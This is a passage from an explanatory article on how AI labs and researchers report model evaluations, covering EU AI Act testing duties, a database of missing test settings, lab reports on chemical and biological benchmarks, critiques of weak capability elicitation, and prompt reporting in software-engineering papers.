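*EvalCards* notes that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes in more detail how companies can meet their duties under the Act.

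According to the network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the testers meant to measure and not a fault in the test. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network would lack internal validity if the system prompt told the model to refuse, and would lack external validity if the test network was much easier to attack than real ones.

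Nobody can rerun a test without its prompt, so a company that has to show its evaluations are reproducible must at least keep the prompts. But this doesn't mean it must publish them, since it could give them to a regulator or an outside tester, who could repeat the evaluation in private. That would be a real check on the company's safety claims, but it wouldn't help a mathematician or a customer who wanted to know how the company got a score in a launch announcement.

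### Missing settings in public scores

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a public database of about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models as part of *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project from the similarly named *EvalCards*. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric into 50,461 combinations, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic piece of information needed to rerun the test.

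The required fields don't include the prompt, so this figure isn't the share of results with a secret prompt. For an ordinary benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues require the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and the maximum number of tokens, which was missing from 95.6%. For tests of agents, they also require the software around the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The evaluation plan and the limits were missing every time.

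A lab could therefore publish its full prompt and still count among the 96.5% because it left out the temperature, while a lab that published the temperature and token limit could pass with its prompt kept secret. The database has a field for the prompt template, which Ghosh and colleagues mention as an input to their check, but it isn't on their list of required fields. In its default plain-language mode, their website shows the warning "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" for any result that fails the check. A policymaker who reads this could easily conclude that a lab had hidden its prompt when only the token limit was missing.

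The missing settings still matter because an outsider who has the prompt but not the token limit could get a very different score. Sarkar's test of 11 models showed that a limit that is too low can turn most answers into failures.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared database entries from developers and independent testers, using 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the independent testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, so the gap can't be explained by developers running different tests.

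But the gap may partly reflect how the data got into the database. Ghosh and colleagues collected results by converting the output of common testing programs, copying leaderboards and accepting contributions. Independent testers who use one of those programs probably have their settings recorded automatically. If a lab printed its temperature in a footnote to a long report, the database might not include it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that labs rarely publish settings in machine-readable form, but weaker evidence that they keep them secret. Even the independent testers left out about five-sixths of the basic information.

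Outsiders can rarely check one score against another, because about 98% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database have results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. Readers would need both the prompts and the settings to find the cause of the rest.

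### Three labs' reports on biological tests

AI labs usually release a new model with a long report, often called a system card or model card, that includes safety test results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of these reports: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two people scored the report separately, then resolved disagreements with the third. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

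None of the three reports included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark, so none can have included a full prompt for these tests, which would contain the question. All three also fell short of STREAM's minimum on elicitation. They may still have included some information about prompts, because a report fails if it omits any required element, such as whether the model had tools. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports give some basic information. Of the three ways to report a prompt, the labs had used partial description at best.

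All three labs used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it. Each report contained something that another left out:

| Report | Human experts' scores | Confidence intervals | Example question | STREAM's minimum on elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
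| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes | No | No |

The labs had evidently not agreed on what to report, and some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. For example, Google DeepMind could have added expert scores without running another test, because SecureBio had already measured them.

Even a short description of a test can be useful to a specialist. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older model o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, and mentioned that the models had to pick a single correct answer from a list. On a harder version that SecureBio later recommended, in which a model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the scores on the easier version were close to the highest it could usefully measure. A reader who knew the format could have suspected this, whereas the two scores alone make it look as if o3 knew no more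 about practical virology than o1.

Anthropic's report gave less detail about one private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. It described the topic but not whether the questions required isolated facts or a plan with several steps, which would be far more worrying. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the pathogen's name removed. One question out of 33 would do little damage even if it ended up in training data.

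These findings come from reports published between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the labs could not have been trying to meet it. Reports on later models may contain more, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they chose these three companies for having some of the most detailed reports available. Some competitors had published no report on their main models, or too little about biology to compare.

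Gaps also appear in ordinary benchmark scores, including those of a Chinese lab. *EvalCards* could identify the metric for only five of the 11 benchmark scores it lists for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. All 11 scores are in a column for "alternative prompting", but the table doesn't explain what the prompting was. The space for safety results is empty. For OLMo 2, *EvalCards* could at least label the type of prompt for seven of nine scores. Nobody could rerun the Qwen scores from the card, though a small model from 2025 isn't a fair guide to what Alibaba publishes about its best models today.

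Publishing prompts is harder to justify for biological tests than for the successes whose prompts OpenAI has published, because the questions can be hazardous. But that hazard doesn't explain why a report would leave out the sampling temperature or the number of attempts.

### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI labs' safety practices, published a broader criticism at about the same time, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rarely explain why their test results mean that a model is safe. He also argues that they underestimate their models' capabilities through weak elicitation and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

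An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lying. A lab decides to add stronger safeguards if its new model can solve at least 50 of 100 laboratory problems. With good tools and instructions, the model could solve 70. But 20 of those 70 require opening a data file, and the testers' scaffold has no tool for that. On another 15, the model stops after a few steps because the prompt doesn't include an instruction to continue. The model scores 35, so the lab reports that it is well below the threshold and releases it without the extra safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse the model can then add a file reader, instruct it to keep trying, and use it to solve 70 of the problems.

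The lab could truthfully say that the model "had access to tools" in this test. An example prompt would list the tools, and an expert might notice that one was missing. The prompt might also show that the model wasn't told to persist, but readers would need the transcripts to see how often it gave up.

In a test of ordinary ability, the lab would probably fix the same faults quickly. It wants a high score, so its engineers would look at the failures and fix the scaffold. In a test of dangerous ability, the lab welcomes a low score, and staff with a release date to meet have less reason to look for a fault behind it. Outsiders do have a reason to look, so disclosure is especially useful for these tests.

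Stein-Perlman gives several real examples, one of which concerns part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, but METR had already reached 0.51 with the predecessor. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the 0.03 gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but concedes that there may have been a good reason and asks Anthropic to explain.

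In the most extreme example, Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was actually dangerous, but Meta's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and the same method could have missed a dangerous one.

The number of attempts can have almost as large an effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would produce roughly this change, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI and Anthropic counted only one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had once planned to count a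 task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide a large part of a model's ability, but not how often this happens. The international network warns that testers can also make the opposite error, by tailoring their elicitation so closely to one test that they overestimate what a model can do elsewhere.

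Labs often test a version of the model without its safety training, so that refusals don't lower the score. But the changes that stop a model from refusing may also make it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. STREAM therefore asks labs to state which version they tested and which safeguards were active, neither of which a prompt would reveal.

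Better prompts would also not fix Stein-Perlman's main complaint, which is that the reasoning from scores to claims is missing. OpenAI's report gave o3's results on four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, so nobody could blame weak elicitation for hiding the danger. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached its threshold for high risk. It didn't explain how it had reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

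Under STREAM, a lab should also say what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before the test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met this criterion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Stein-Perlman objects that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on.

### Academic papers on software engineering

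Researchers outside the labs publish their prompts more often, at least in software engineering. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) examined 286 papers that used language models for tasks such as writing or testing code, all from the field's three leading conferences. They also asked 612 people who had reviewed papers for these conferences what authors should report, and analysed 89 of the 105 replies.

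| What authors could report | Reviewers who consider it essential | Papers that do it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | 82.0% | 16.4% |
| The exact prompts | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| The reasons for the design of the prompts | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| How they refined the prompts | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| The choice of prompt as a possible weakness of the study | 60.7% | 23.4% |

The papers nearly meet the reviewers' expectations for reporting prompts but fall far short of them for model versions. Many authors wrote only "GPT-4" or "GPT-3.5", which each referred to several models over time. Korn and colleagues suggest that some authors don't realize that companies update models without changing their names.

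A prompt that counts as "exact" in this table may still be incomplete, because Korn and colleagues accepted templates with blanks. They also used one themselves. Language models helped them select the papers, and the system prompt they print for this task describes what each of its four worked examples contains but leaves out the examples themselves. The omission hardly matters here because people checked this step afterward, but in a capability claim those examples could be the most important part of the prompt.

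In 53.5% of the papers, nothing indicates that the authors revised their prompts. Some probably did and left it out, in which case the published prompt could be the best of many. Fewer than a third of the reviewers considered it essential to report refinement, although about half thought it desirable. Several complained that authors rarely explain how they arrived at a prompt. Readers need this information to judge whether a benchmark score depends on a lucky choice of prompt, but the field's authors and reviewers generally don't treat it as a basic requirement.

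The survey has limits. People who care about prompts were more likely to answer it, and the papers go back to 2022, so current practice may be better. The comparison with labs is also rough, because Reed and colleagues assessed three reports against a demanding list, while Korn and colleagues only checked whether the prompt was included. Academic authors also have few secrets to protect, since they mostly test companies' models on harmless tasks.

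Still, about 70% of these papers include at least some of their prompts word for word, though no law requires it and page limits are strict. One reviewer mentioned those limits as an understandable reason for leaving prompts out. A lab's report can run to hundreds of pages, but the lab decides for itself when the report is good enough to publish. Conference papers have to get past reviewers, most of whom expect to see the prompts and can reject a paper that lacks them. Even so, Korn and colleagues point out that about a third of reviewers don't consider exact prompts essential, so authors who leave them out may never hear a complaint.
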